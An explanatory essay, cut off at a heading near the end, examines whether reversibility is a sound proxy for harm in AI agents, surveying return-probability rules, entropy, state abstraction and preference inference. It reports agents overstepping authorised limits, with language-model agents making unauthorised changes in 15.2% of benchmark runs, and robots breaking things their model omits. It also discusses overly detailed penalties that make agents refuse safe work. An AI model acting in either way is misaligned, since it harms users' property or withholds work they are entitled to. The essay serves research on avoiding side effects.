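# Whether reversibility is the right proxy for avoiding harm

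## What is a reversibility rule, and why might it prevent harm?

A reversibility rule is a constraint, penalty or approval step that discourages an AI agent from taking actions it may not be able to undo. Robotics researchers developed such rules to stop machines from wrecking themselves while they learned. Companies that sell language-model agents (programs that send email, edit files and run commands on a person's behalf) now give their models similar instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guide to how its models should behave, tells them to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones". A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for.

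The theory behind these rules is that a mistake does little lasting damage if someone can undo it. Engineers therefore use reversibility as a measurable proxy for harm. They can define mathematically what it means for an agent to be able to return to an earlier state, but they usually can't define harm that precisely.

### States, policies and the way back

Most technical work on the subject models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states, each describing the world at one moment, and a set of actions. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state and a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

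*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and that will probably knock over a vase of water in its way. In a simpler version, a robot crosses a three-by-three grid from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side. The vase stands on the centre square and breaks if the robot drives through. A state records the robot's square and whether the vase is whole, so there are seventeen states, eight with the vase whole and nine with it broken. Suppose the robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step, the scale used in the test environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The straight path takes two steps and earns 48 points, while the detour takes four and earns 46, so the policy that earns the most reward breaks the vase.

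The return probability is the chance of getting back to a given earlier state under the best available policy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it as

R(x; y) = max over π of P(N < ∞)

where x is the present state, y is the earlier one, π ranges over policies and N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y. After the detour, the robot can drive back to its starting square with the vase still whole, so the return probability is 1. After the straight path it is 0. The quantity measures ability and not intention: an agent that could go back and never does still scores 1. It also ignores time, so a return that takes a million steps counts as much as one that takes two.

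An environment is ergodic if the agent can reach every state from every other. The room with the vase is not ergodic, because the robot can move freely among the eight states with a whole vase and among the nine with a broken one, but can cross only from the first group to the second. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe ergodicity as the condition that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They observe that most learning algorithms with good theoretical guarantees assumed ergodicity, although most physical machines would break long before exploring much.

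### Getting home with probability delta

Their illustration is a robot helicopter learning to fly. A novice human pilot keeps the machine so low that cutting the power still lands it safely. A helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own. To demand a certain return would be too strict, since some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the system, so Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose a safety level, δ (delta). Informally, a policy is δ-safe if someone could stop it at any time and the agent could then get home with probability at least δ. In lightly simplified notation, the requirement is that there exists a return policy for which

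E_belief [ E_out [ P_back (S_T → s₀) ] ] ≥ δ

In the formula, s₀ is the home state, T is the time when the agent is recalled (perhaps because fuel is running low), and S_T is the agent's state at that time. P_back is the probability that the return policy gets the agent from S_T to s₀. E_out averages that probability over the states the outbound policy might have reached by time T. E_belief then averages the result over the different ways the agent thinks the world might work, because a helicopter that is still learning does not know its own dynamics exactly.

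Suppose the floor of the nine-square room is wet, and the robot has a one-in-ten chance of toppling the vase each time it squeezes past. If the robot is recalled once it reaches the far side, the vase must survive two passes, one out and one back. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so the trip is acceptable at a safety level of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

Two details of the definition matter in practice. One return policy has to serve for every version of the world the agent considers possible. An agent that knows for certain that one of two paths leads home, but has no idea which, does not count as safe. The recall time in the main version is also random, so δ is an average over possible moments of recall, and a policy can satisfy it overall while running a worse risk at particular moments. (Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter variant that requires a return within a fixed number of steps.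 They also prove that finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, and show that a list of safe states is no substitute for the definition.)

They tested an approximate method on a simulated Mars rover that could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5. With an ordinary exploration algorithm, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With their method at a safety level of 0.98, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain as with the ordinary algorithm, and at 0.70 about eleven times as much, so caution evidently helped. But the rover in the crater was undamaged and had lost only its ability to continue exploring. In exploration that loss is the harm, so the experiment could not have shown cases where an irreversible action is harmless or a reversible one is harmful.

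### Three forms of the rule

A hard constraint, such as the δ-safe condition, forbids acts that leave too small a chance of return. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) introduced another for simulated robots, which trains one policy to do the task and a second to put everything back. Before each action, the program checks an estimate of the reset policy's chance of success. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising that threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of outside resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task.

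A penalty lets the agent take an irreversible action but reduces its reward for doing so. Leike and colleagues suggested such a penalty, which they called a "reversibility regularizer". In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent that enters an irreversible state receives a reward lower than any the task gives for as long as it stays there, and a human resets the environment when the agent asks for help. If the penalty is moderate, a large enough task reward can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties for this reason, since an agent under a strict constraint could never break an egg to make an omelette.

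An approval step passes the decision to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, recommends human control points throughout an agent's work. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the agencies want human approval for high-impact or difficult-to-reverse actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort an agent's calls to its software tools into five classes by how recoverable the effects are. By default, their program asks the user before any call in the three least recoverable classes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states the underlying principle that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should have beforehand.

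Real rules mix these forms. In one example from the *Model Spec*, a user wants old promotional emails deleted and unread newsletters cancelled. In the reply OpenAI recommends, the assistant offers to archive the emails instead, and to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. This replaces an irreversible act with a reversible one and adds an approval step for the unsubscribing.

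### The case for the proxy

Designers cannot list every harm in advance. They can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but as Amodei and colleagues note, the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. Leike and colleagues call explicit lists "labor-intensive and brittle". *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a harm that designers were unlikely to have foreseen, in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. A reversibility rule applies to the vase, the socket and the wall without needing a separate penalty for each.

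An agent can also estimate its chance of return without knowing what anybody values, because the estimate requires only a model of how the world responds to actions. Eysenbach and colleagues trained their reset policy by rewarding it for reaching states that resemble the starting ones. They describe the method as a way to learn safety rules that people would otherwise have to write by hand, such as that a robot should avoid hitting itself except when clapping. Because the estimates can be poor in states the agent has never seen, they trained several estimators, so that a cautious user could block an action if any one of them gave too low a chance of return.

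A reversibility rule still depends on a value judgment, because someone has to decide that the starting state is worth returning to. Amodei and colleagues give a reason to think it usually is. People have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. This seems right for a furnished office, but it is less convincing when the starting state is already bad, as with a house on fire.

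In my reading of this literature, the strongest argument for a reversibility rule rests on the likelihood of error, so it would hold even if most irreversible acts were harmless.

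## If almost every act is physically irreversible, what can "reversible" mean?

A robot that drives across a room and back does not return the room to its exact earlier state. Its motors have warmed the air, its wheels have shed a little rubber, and the dust lies differently. No robot could comply with a reversibility rule that required exact restoration. Nineteenth-century physicists faced the related puzzle of why heat and gases behave irreversibly when the laws for their molecules work equally well forward and backward in time. Their answer also helps define "reversible" here.

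### Why a gas does not go back

Lebowitz (2021), in *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, sets out the standard account. A microstate of a gas gives the position and momentum of every particle. If someone could reverse all the velocities at once, the particles would retrace their paths, so nothing in the laws forbids a return. A macrostate is a much cruder description. A physicist might divide the box into cells and record only how many particles each cell holds, with their total momentum and energy, to within some tolerance. A great many microstates fit the same macrostate, and Ludwig Boltzmann defined a macrostate's entropy by how many:

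S = k log |Γ_M|

Here Γ_M is the set of microstates that fit macrostate M, the bars stand for its volume in the space of all microstates, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into joules per kelvin.

These volumes differ enormously. For a gas of N particles, the macrostate with every particle in the left half of the box has about 2^−N times the volume of the one with the particles spread evenly, and in a visible amount of gas N is above 10^20. Nearly every microstate with all the particles in the left half therefore evolves into an evenly spread one. Some evenly spread microstates would evolve back, but they are a tiny fraction of the total. On this account, the second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, describes what almost all microstates do. It also depends on the initial conditions, because a gas can only spread out if it starts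 out confined. Lebowitz traces such low-entropy starting points back to the very low entropy of the early universe.

A return is still possible in principle. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that an isolated system confined to a finite range of states will, from almost any starting point, eventually come back as close to that point as one likes. The average wait is inversely proportional to the share of states that count as a return. If 100 molecules in a box fell into a fresh random arrangement a billion times a second, the average wait to find them all in the left half would be 2^100 arrangements, or about 40 trillion years, some 3,000 times the age of the universe. A litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, so the wait would be far longer.

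This is a problem for the return probability, which puts no limit on how long the return may take. In a perfectly sealed room, almost every act would count as reversible to within any tolerance, because the room would eventually return by itself. In a real room, which leaks heat through its walls, almost no act would count as reversible. Neither result is useful to an engineer. A deadline for the return would rule out the extremely long waits, but the robot would still have to put back every molecule.

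### The entropy of a broken vase

One might try to use entropy itself as the measure, and penalise an agent for how much of it the agent adds to the world. A short calculation shows why this would fail. When an amount of heat Q flows into surroundings at temperature T, their entropy rises by Q/T. A person gives off about 100 watts even at rest. In the ten seconds it takes to cross a room, that comes to 1,000 joules, and at 300 kelvin (27 °C) the surroundings gain

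1,000 / 300 ≈ 3.3 joules per kelvin.

A one-kilogram vase that falls one metre releases 1 × 9.8 × 1 = 9.8 joules. If all of that ends up as heat, the gain is

9.8 / 300 ≈ 0.03 joules per kelvin.

By this measure, crossing the room is a hundred times as irreversible as smashing the vase, and standing still for ten seconds is about as irreversible as crossing the room. Boiling a litre of water for tea takes about 335,000 joules, which makes it about 34,000 times as irreversible as smashing the vase.

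Ignoring the heat and counting only the disorder of the fragments would not help. Suppose the vase breaks into 1,000 pieces, each of which could lie in 10^30 distinguishable positions, a generous estimate. The entropy of that disorder is k × 1,000 × ln(10^30), or about 10^−18 joules per kelvin, which is far less than the entropy produced by the heat of a single footstep. The owner misses the one arrangement in which the pieces made a vase, but that arrangement has no special importance in thermodynamics.

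### Clocks and dust

Decision models have the same difficulty when their states are too detailed. Suppose the state of the nine-square room with the vase also includes a clock that counts steps. No action can turn the clock back, so the probability of returning to any earlier state is 0, whether the robot breaks the vase, drives around it or waits. Including the position of every dust grain would have nearly the same effect, since the robot cannot put each grain back.

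A hard constraint would then forbid everything, including doing nothing. A penalty that applies equally to every step would favor shorter paths. Suppose the robot loses c points for every step it cannot undo, which is every step when the state includes the clock. The straight path through the vase then earns 48 − 2c points and the detour earns 46 − 4c, so the penalty increases the advantage of breaking the vase from 2 points to 2 + 2c.

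In practice, agents can sometimes observe a clock, because training runs often have a time limit and designers let the agent see the elapsed time. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes a grid world in which the agent observes both its location and the time. Once the agent follows a fixed route from a fixed start, the time alone determines its location, so its policy may come to depend on the clock rather than the observed location.

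### What merging states does

The physicists' way out was to describe the gas by macrostates. The counterpart in a decision model is a state abstraction, which groups detailed states into classes and treats the members of a class as the same. An act is then reversible, relative to that abstraction, if the agent can get back to any state in the class it came from. With [y] for the class that contains y,

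R(x; [y]) = max over π of P(π gets from x to some state in [y])

Merging states can raise this probability but never lower it. Suppose the best policy for getting back to y succeeds with probability p. Because y is a member of [y], the same policy gets back to [y] with probability at least p, and the best policy for reaching [y] does at least as well. The argument also applies when we replace a class with a larger one that contains it.

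The table below applies four abstractions to the room with the vase. Each entry is the probability of returning to the state before the act, as that abstraction describes it.

| What the state records | Drive one square over clear floor | Drive through the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all states in one class) | 1 | 1 |
| The robot's square | 1 | 1 |
| The robot's square and the vase | 1 | 0 |
| The robot's square, the vase and a clock | 0 | 0 |

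Only one of the four abstractions separates the harmless act from the harmful one, and a designer can't tell which one from the mathematics alone. But the proof shows that leaving out something people care about can only make acts seem more reversible than they are, so the agent will break things that its model doesn't contain. It also shows that adding needless detail can only make acts seem less reversible, so the agent will refuse work it could safely do.

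The proof assumes that the agent still sees the detailed state when it chooses its actions, and that only the target has grown. If the agent can no longer tell merged states apart, its chance of return can fall. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent had this problem, because it knew that one of two paths led home but not which. If each path is equally likely to be the right one and the wrong one ends in an open stairwell, a robot that can't tell them apart gets home only half the time, while one that can always gets home.

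### Learning which way time runs

If designers can't write down the right description by hand, perhaps an agent could learn from experience which changes only go one way. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, tried this with a function h that assigns a number to every state. They choose h so that, on average, the number rises as much as possible from each step to the next. In one version they maximise

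E[ h(s_t+1) − h(s_t) ] − λ E[ (h(s_t+1) − h(s_t))² ]

where s_t is the state at step t, and the squared term, with weight λ, keeps h from growing without limit. If an agent goes from one state to another as often as it comes back, the rises and falls cancel, and the best h gives both states the same value. If a change only ever happens in one direction, h can rise every time it happens. Like entropy, h goes up with irreversible changes, and the method learns it without rewards or labels.

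Their main test used a seven-by-seven grid with vases on about half the squares, where a vase vanished if the agent entered its square. They trained a neural network on 4,096 random walks of 128 steps each. The learned h stayed level while the agent moved around and jumped by roughly the same amount whenever it broke a vase, so h was in effect a measure of how many vases were broken. In Sokoban, a puzzle whose player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall. They also tested a particle moving randomly in a bowl-shaped force field. This system has a known arrow of time, its free energy, which combines energy and entropy and can only fall. The learned function agreed with it well, though not perfectly.

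However, h depends on what usually happens, not on what an agent could undo if it tried. In one Sokoban run, the agent managed to move a box away from the wall, and h fell again. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery. If the training data came from a kintsugi workshop, h would rise as broken vases became whole, and a penalty on rises in h would discourage repair. Averaging over all possible policies would avoid this, but the computation isn't feasible, so they used random actions. An agent acting randomly is unlikely to mend a vase, but it is also unlikely to explore much of a complicated environment.

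The method also needs friction, or something like it. In Mountain Car, a standard control problem about a car in a valley, the learned h was uninformative until the researchers added friction. It was then highest for a car standing still at the bottom, where friction brings most cars without harming them. In a simulated tomato garden, the usual direction of change was harmful, since plants dried out unless the agent watered them. There, h rose as the plants lost moisture, and each watering lowered it by an amount that closely followed the moisture gained. So h can be a good guide to harm when neglect or clumsiness causes the damage. But it rose even while watering could still have saved the plants, so it wasn't measuring reversibility in the strict sense.

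Rahaman and colleagues tested the clock problem. When they added random noise to the state, the jumps in h for broken vases remained easy to see. When they added a clock, h rose at every step, and most of the jumps still stood out, but from a higher baseline. In another experiment, they penalized an agent for jumps in h while it learned to reach a goal. The agent broke fewer vases but reached the goal less often. They hadn't checked that a route without vases existed, and with vases on half the squares there often can't have been one, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in success came from excessive caution.

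Later work has mostly changed what the program learns. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains it to put pairs of moments from the agent's past in order. If one always comes after the other, an irreversible step probably lies between them. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object that the learned order can reflect the agent's habits rather than facts about the world, and that the fixed time window misses longer ways back. They instead count how often the agent returns to the same state within K steps, though that count still depends on where the agent chose to go. On CliffWalking, a small grid with a cliff along one edge, their system reduced falls by more than 99.8%. When they removed its parts one at a time, the crucial one was a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state after a step that looks bad. Such a rollback is possible in a simulator but not in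 a room with a vase, so I take the result as evidence for being able to undo a step more than for estimating reversibility.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to measuring what an agent could do. From recorded runs, without rewards or failure labels, its program learns how many steps it takes to get from one state to another, which can differ by direction. Falling through thin ice takes one step, but no recorded run climbs out, so training keeps raising the estimated time for the way back. In the paper's worked example, a path over the ice takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls in and uses up all 50 steps of the episode. The path therefore takes an expected 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, against 20 for a detour, so the planner takes the detour. The planner had the highest average success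 rate in the paper's comparison on nine simulated tasks. But it counts an irreversible outcome against a plan only if the outcome delays the goal, so it would not penalize a robot that breaks the vase and still arrives on time.

It is also unclear how much comparing forward and backward time contributes. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes a detector for abnormal conditions, such as corrupted sensor readings. The detector compares how well one model predicts each step forwards with how well another reconstructs it backwards. Across six simulated environments, the forward model alone was about as accurate as the full detector and raised the alarm sooner, and the paper recommends using it alone. The study looked for faults rather than harm, so it doesn't settle the matter, but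 it is a reason to check whether ordinary prediction could explain a success before crediting time reversal.

### Counting only large, predictable differences

Another proposal is to treat two states as the same unless the difference between them will have large and predictable consequences. Changes in dust and air currents can then be ignored, and a shuffled pack of cards is still a shuffled pack after another shuffle. Because weather is chaotic, moving a robot's arm might cause a hurricane next year, but as far as anyone can tell it is just as likely to prevent one, so the robot may move its arm. If the robot could calculate which movement would cause the hurricane, the difference would count. This answers the objection from physics. Crossing the room is reversible, even though every molecule has moved, because the molecules' new positions have no large, predictable consequences.

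But what is predictable depends on who is predicting. An agent with a poor model of the world foresees few consequences, so it merges more states. By the result above, it will then judge more acts reversible and be less cautious. A designer could instead have the agent treat states as distinct until it has shown that the difference between them doesn't matter. But agents can seldom show this, so many trivial differences, such as moved dust, would again make acts count as irreversible.

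A threshold for "large" doesn't divide states into classes either. Suppose a difference of less than ten litres in a 1,000-litre pond has no important effect, and an agent takes out one litre a day. Each day's pond counts as the same as the previous day's, so if the agent treats all the states along this chain as one class, a full pond counts as the same as an empty one. Fixed boundaries, say at every tenth litre, would prevent this, but then removing a cupful would count as a change if it crossed a boundary, while removing nine litres between boundaries would not. It would be better to compare the pond with its starting state, although somebody has to choose the starting point.

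It is still unclear what "large" measures. If it means energy, a machine can measure it without knowing anyone's values, but the walk across the room involved a hundred times more energy than breaking the vase, and a misplaced decimal point in a prescription involves almost none. If it means importance to the people affected, the proposal gives much more sensible answers, but the agent then needs to know what those people value, which a reversibility rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Even whether a refilled bucket of water is the same as before depends on what its owner wanted the water for.

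## Who decides which differences between two states matter?

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking a bucket of water from the edge into the pool on the way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. Armstrong says that whether the robot could undo the spill depends on what people care about.

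Suppose the bucket holds 10 litres and the pool holds 10,000 once the two have mixed. If people care only about the volume, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the balance of salts, the robot might restore that too, but only with careful measurement and a lot of work. If they care about the specific molecules, the kick is irreversible, because the refilled bucket would contain only about 10 millilitres of the original water. Armstrong imagines a case for each: an ordinary bucket of water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, and water from the last bath a beloved husband took before he died.

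The water could be chemically identical in all three cases. If the robot's penalty depends only on physical facts about the water, a kick incurs the same penalty and saves the same amount of time in each case. The robot will therefore make the same choice each time, and in at least one case it will be wrong. Recording the water in more detail wouldn't help because, as with the clock and the dust, it would only make the ordinary water seem irreplaceable too. The robot could tell the cases apart if its model also covered the owner, including what the owner remembers and would say if asked, but that would be a model of the owner's preferences. Armstrong concludes that any useful measure of irreversibility has to include some information about what people value.

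Armstrong added a note to the post to rule out the solution of having the robot walk around every bucket. Any act permanently ruins some conceivable goal, such as keeping a certain air molecule where it is, so a robot that avoided every act that might do such damage could not act at all. The robot also ought to kick the bucket sometimes, for instance if a fire has broken out across the pool and the bucket holds only water. So the robot has to know when a kick is forbidden, allowed or required, and it can't work that out from the chemistry of the water.

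### Replies to the bucket

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on such penalties, replied below the post that designers can adjust both the overall weight of the penalty against the task reward and a separate weight on each state the robot might put out of reach, or on each goal it might make harder to attain. Suppose running through the pool saves 5 points and the penalty for kicking over the bucket is β × w, where β is the overall weight and w is the weight on states in which the original water is still in the bucket. With β = 1, the robot kicks over ordinary water with w = 1 and walks around the bath water with w = 100. If a fire breaks out across the pool, the designer can lower β to 0.01, and the robot will then kick over even the bath water, for a penalty of 1 point.

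In this example, only w distinguishes the bath water from ordinary water. Lowering β also makes the robot a hundred times less careful about everything else, including any vases on the way. So human preferences enter through w. Krakovna accepts this, but thinks people might not have to supply those preferences directly, because a robot could infer them from the starting state.

Alex Turner (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, argues that comparing states is the wrong way to measure impact. Turner had proposed a penalty on changes in attainable utility, which is how well an agent could still do at a given goal. On his account, an event matters to people when it changes their ability to get what they want. Losing one's keys barely changes the world physically, but it can matter a great deal. In a comment, Kaj Sotala gives the converse example of moving a pile of money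 from the moon to Alpha Centauri, an enormous physical change that makes no difference to anyone's prospects if the money was already out of reach.

This account handles all three buckets correctly. The bereaved owner wanted to keep that water and now can't, however small the physical change. But, as another commenter objected, a robot could apply the account only if it knew what the owner wanted. Turner answered that the theory explains why people find events important, and that he hadn't yet discussed what to build. Since inferring people's wants directly looks hard, he would rather design agents that have no incentive to take power away from people, so that people can still get the agents to do what they want. This requirement is weaker, and a robot could meet it and still spill the bath water.

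Turner also holds that his theory works with any description of the world that can represent what people care about. Krakovna answered that a designer with no information about preferences can't know whether a description meets that condition.

Michael Cohen suggested how a penalty might get the first two buckets right without any such information. For most goals, a bucket with the same salts is as good as the original, so all that matters is the cost of remaking the mixture. Kicking over an expensive mixture sets back every goal that needed it by roughly that cost, while kicking over a cheap one does little damage. A penalty that averaged these losses over many goals would protect the industrial water more than the ordinary water, as people would want. (Cohen was unsure whether Turner's penalty really behaves this way.)

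Averaging over goals would not protect the bath water. Hardly any goals depend on those particular molecules, so the owner's attachment gets almost no weight, because the average measures how common a goal is rather than how much it matters to the person who has it. The result also depends on how the designer picks the goals. As Armstrong told Turner, randomly selected goals may or may not include some about salt content or exact molecules, and the robot will be too careful or too careless accordingly.

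Krakovna wrote that a penalty may use information about preferences as long as it needs less than teaching a machine human values in general would, and Armstrong replied that they were "in full agreement". In his words, such methods require "some but not all of human preferences". They need some because of cases like the bucket, but not all, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact. Turner continued to disagree about what a penalty has to achieve. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Krakovna said that it is probably impossible to build a measure that is both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah.

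The bucket example supports that claim most clearly for personal attachments, because the designer has to know more to account for more unusual preferences. Burning down a house, by contrast, ruins nearly every plan anyone could have for it, so a penalty could discourage arson without anyone telling the robot who lives there or what they like.

### What the task ignores

Krakovna also suggested in the interview that the description of the world should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in what people value. Computer scientists already have a precise way to define the coarsest adequate description, called bisimulation, but it is relative to the reward for a task. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the standard definition. A bisimulation sorts states into classes so that, whenever s and s′ are in the same class, two equations hold for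 every action a:

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

P(next state is in C | s, a) = P(next state is in C | s′, a), for every class C

The first equation means that the two states give the same immediate reward, and the second that they lead to each class with the same probability. An agent that sees only the coarsest such classes can earn as much reward as one that sees everything. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car, which needs to track traffic signals but not the leaves on nearby trees. Their program learns approximate classes from experience and earned the highest average reward in their comparison on control tasks with distracting images added.

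In the nine-square room, neither the reward for reaching the goal nor the penalty for each step depends on the vase. From the starting square, any action the robot takes earns the same reward and leads to the same square whether the vase is whole or broken. The same holds from every other square, so the whole-vase and broken-vase states satisfy both equations, and the seventeen states collapse into nine classes, one for each square. In this nine-class description, the robot can undo driving through the vase by driving back.

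The coarsest bisimulation discards information about any side effect that doesn't affect the task's later reward, and a reversibility rule needs that information. Adding a reward for keeping a vase intact would fix this, but the designer would then have to list the harm in advance.

The definition allows the vase states to stay separate. Freed and colleagues point out that putting every state in its own class also satisfies the equations, though this keeps differences in the clock and the dust as well. In their program, the pressure to drop irrelevant detail comes from a limit on how much information the model can carry, and there is no reason to use that capacity on a vase that never affects the reward.

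A designer could instead require the equations to hold for several tasks at once. If a later task is to put flowers in the vase for a dinner party, an example Krakovna uses, then whole and broken vases stay in separate classes. But if the list included every conceivable task, no states would merge, because for any two states some task rewards one and not the other. Human preferences therefore enter through the choice of tasks. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) observes that methods of state abstraction differ mainly in what information they treat as important.

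Language-model agents could have the same blind spot. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to condense what an agent remembers, and tests whether the agent still performs its task as well. An agent that deletes old files to free disk space might perform just as well without remembering which files had backups.

### Preferences in the starting state

Amodei and colleagues had noted that people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned a similar observation into a method of inference. A robot arrives in a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. It sees only the present state, s₀, and looks for the preferences that make this state most likely:

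θ* = argmax over θ of Σ P(past, s₀ | θ)

Here θ lists how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature of the room, and the sum runs over every past that could have led to s₀. The calculation assumes that Alice usually chose actions that served her preferences.

Suppose that if Alice didn't care about vases, she would have a 50% chance of breaking the one in her path on each trip. The vase would then survive five trips with probability (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. If she cared, it would almost certainly survive, so an intact vase is about 32 times as likely as it would be if she didn't. If her path never went near the vase, it would be intact either way, and the robot would learn nothing from it about whether she cares.

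Shah and colleagues compared this method with two penalties in small simulated rooms. One penalised any change in the room's features, and the other, relative reachability, penalised making states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. The table shows which of them produced the desired behaviour.

| Desired behaviour | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
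|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near Alice's route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave a moving toy train intact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harvest apples without being told | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train supplied with a battery without being told | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Yes | Yes | No |

With the penalty on any change, the robot broke the train at once, since a broken train stays where it is. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery. The inference method started from the fact that one battery was gone and the train was still running, and inferred that Alice wanted it to run. (It also inferred that she didn't want batteries, which fits the evidence nearly as well.)

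The last row counts against the method, because the robot broke a vase, while both penalties protected it without using any information about Alice. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, it had to consider pasts in which she could have broken the vase, and it then avoided the vase.

For this method, the researchers wrote the features by hand, including the number of broken vases, and gave the robot an exact model of how the room worked. The robot learned how much each difference mattered, but people chose which differences to list. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned features and a learned model instead. Its program could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state, though copying a skill is a different test from avoiding side effects.

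Inference from the starting state also misses preferences that people's actions did nothing to satisfy. Shah and colleagues mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but didn't put there. The method might do better with the bath water, because someone who has kept a bucket of it for a year very probably cares about it. But the robot could infer this only if its features included the water's age.

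### Features that people name

People can also tell a robot which differences matter, and a language model can fill in some of what they leave out. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a robot arm that carried a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers described the scene, and the language model GPT-4o had to mark the ones that mattered for a given instruction. With clear instructions, such as "Stay away from the laptop", it found all the relevant numbers, and 79% of those it marked were relevant. With vague instructions, such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and only 53% of those it marked were relevant.

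Missing a relevant number is the more dangerous error for a reversibility rule, since it can hide damage. In the experiment, deleting every number the language model had left unmarked worked poorly. Keeping those numbers and training the robot to rely on them less worked better. But the marks depend on the instruction, so a robot that follows them has no reason to keep track of a vase the speaker forgot to mention.

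*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that lets people correct the list of features as they go. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop to the list, widens the entry to all electronics, and removes an unrelated wooden bowl. In a study, 12 participants rated this system better at understanding their intent than one that could only add features. Removing the bowl makes sense if only the coffee matters, but the robot then has no reason to avoid knocking the bowl off the table.

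The paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense handles widely held preferences but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones". The attachment to the bath water is one such preference. The study couldn't show how the system would handle one, because the researchers assigned the preferences that participants had to teach. Participants watched a simulated robot, so they could object before any coffee reached a real laptop. A robot in a kitchen would have to show its plan before acting, or the correction might come too late.

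A list of objects may not be enough. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) includes a test in which a robot should avoid a laptop while carrying an open cup but not while carrying a closed one. To teach this, the researchers also had to give the robot examples with the closed cup, marked "no preference".

For software agents, people can list the permitted changes directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. Apart from minor bookkeeping, any other change counts as collateral damage, whether or not it is reversible. Eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, went beyond the list in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

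This avoids having to decide which states are similar enough, but somebody still has to write the list. The researchers call their list an auditable default and don't claim it is correct for everyone. In one task, a user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11 a.m., and some of the guests are from outside the company. An agent that sends them new invitations has overstepped, although many users would want their guests to know the new time.

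## How can an agent take the irreversible steps a task needs?

A robot cook has to break eggs to make an omelette, and it can't put them back together. Many other useful acts are irreversible too. A surgeon can't restore a removed appendix, and someone who posts a letter can't get it back out of the postbox. Sometimes a lasting effect is the reason for acting, as with a vaccine.

A hard constraint forbids all of these, however much good they do. Suppose a designer tells the cook to earn as much reward as it can, on the condition that

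R(s_t; s₀) ≥ δ at every step t

where s₀ is the kitchen at the start, s_t is the kitchen at step t, and R is the return probability. Once an egg breaks, R drops to 0 and stays there, so any δ above 0 rules out the omelette, whatever its reward. With δ at 0, the robot may make the omelette, but it may also smash every vase on the way to the stove.

The penalty in *When to Ask for Help* is just as strict, because it replaces the task reward rather than reducing it. The cook would never receive the reward for the omelette, so raising that reward would have no effect. The researchers assumed that the best way to do a task never passes through an irreversible state, which is reasonable for moving mugs and inserting pegs but not for cooking.

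### One weight for every act

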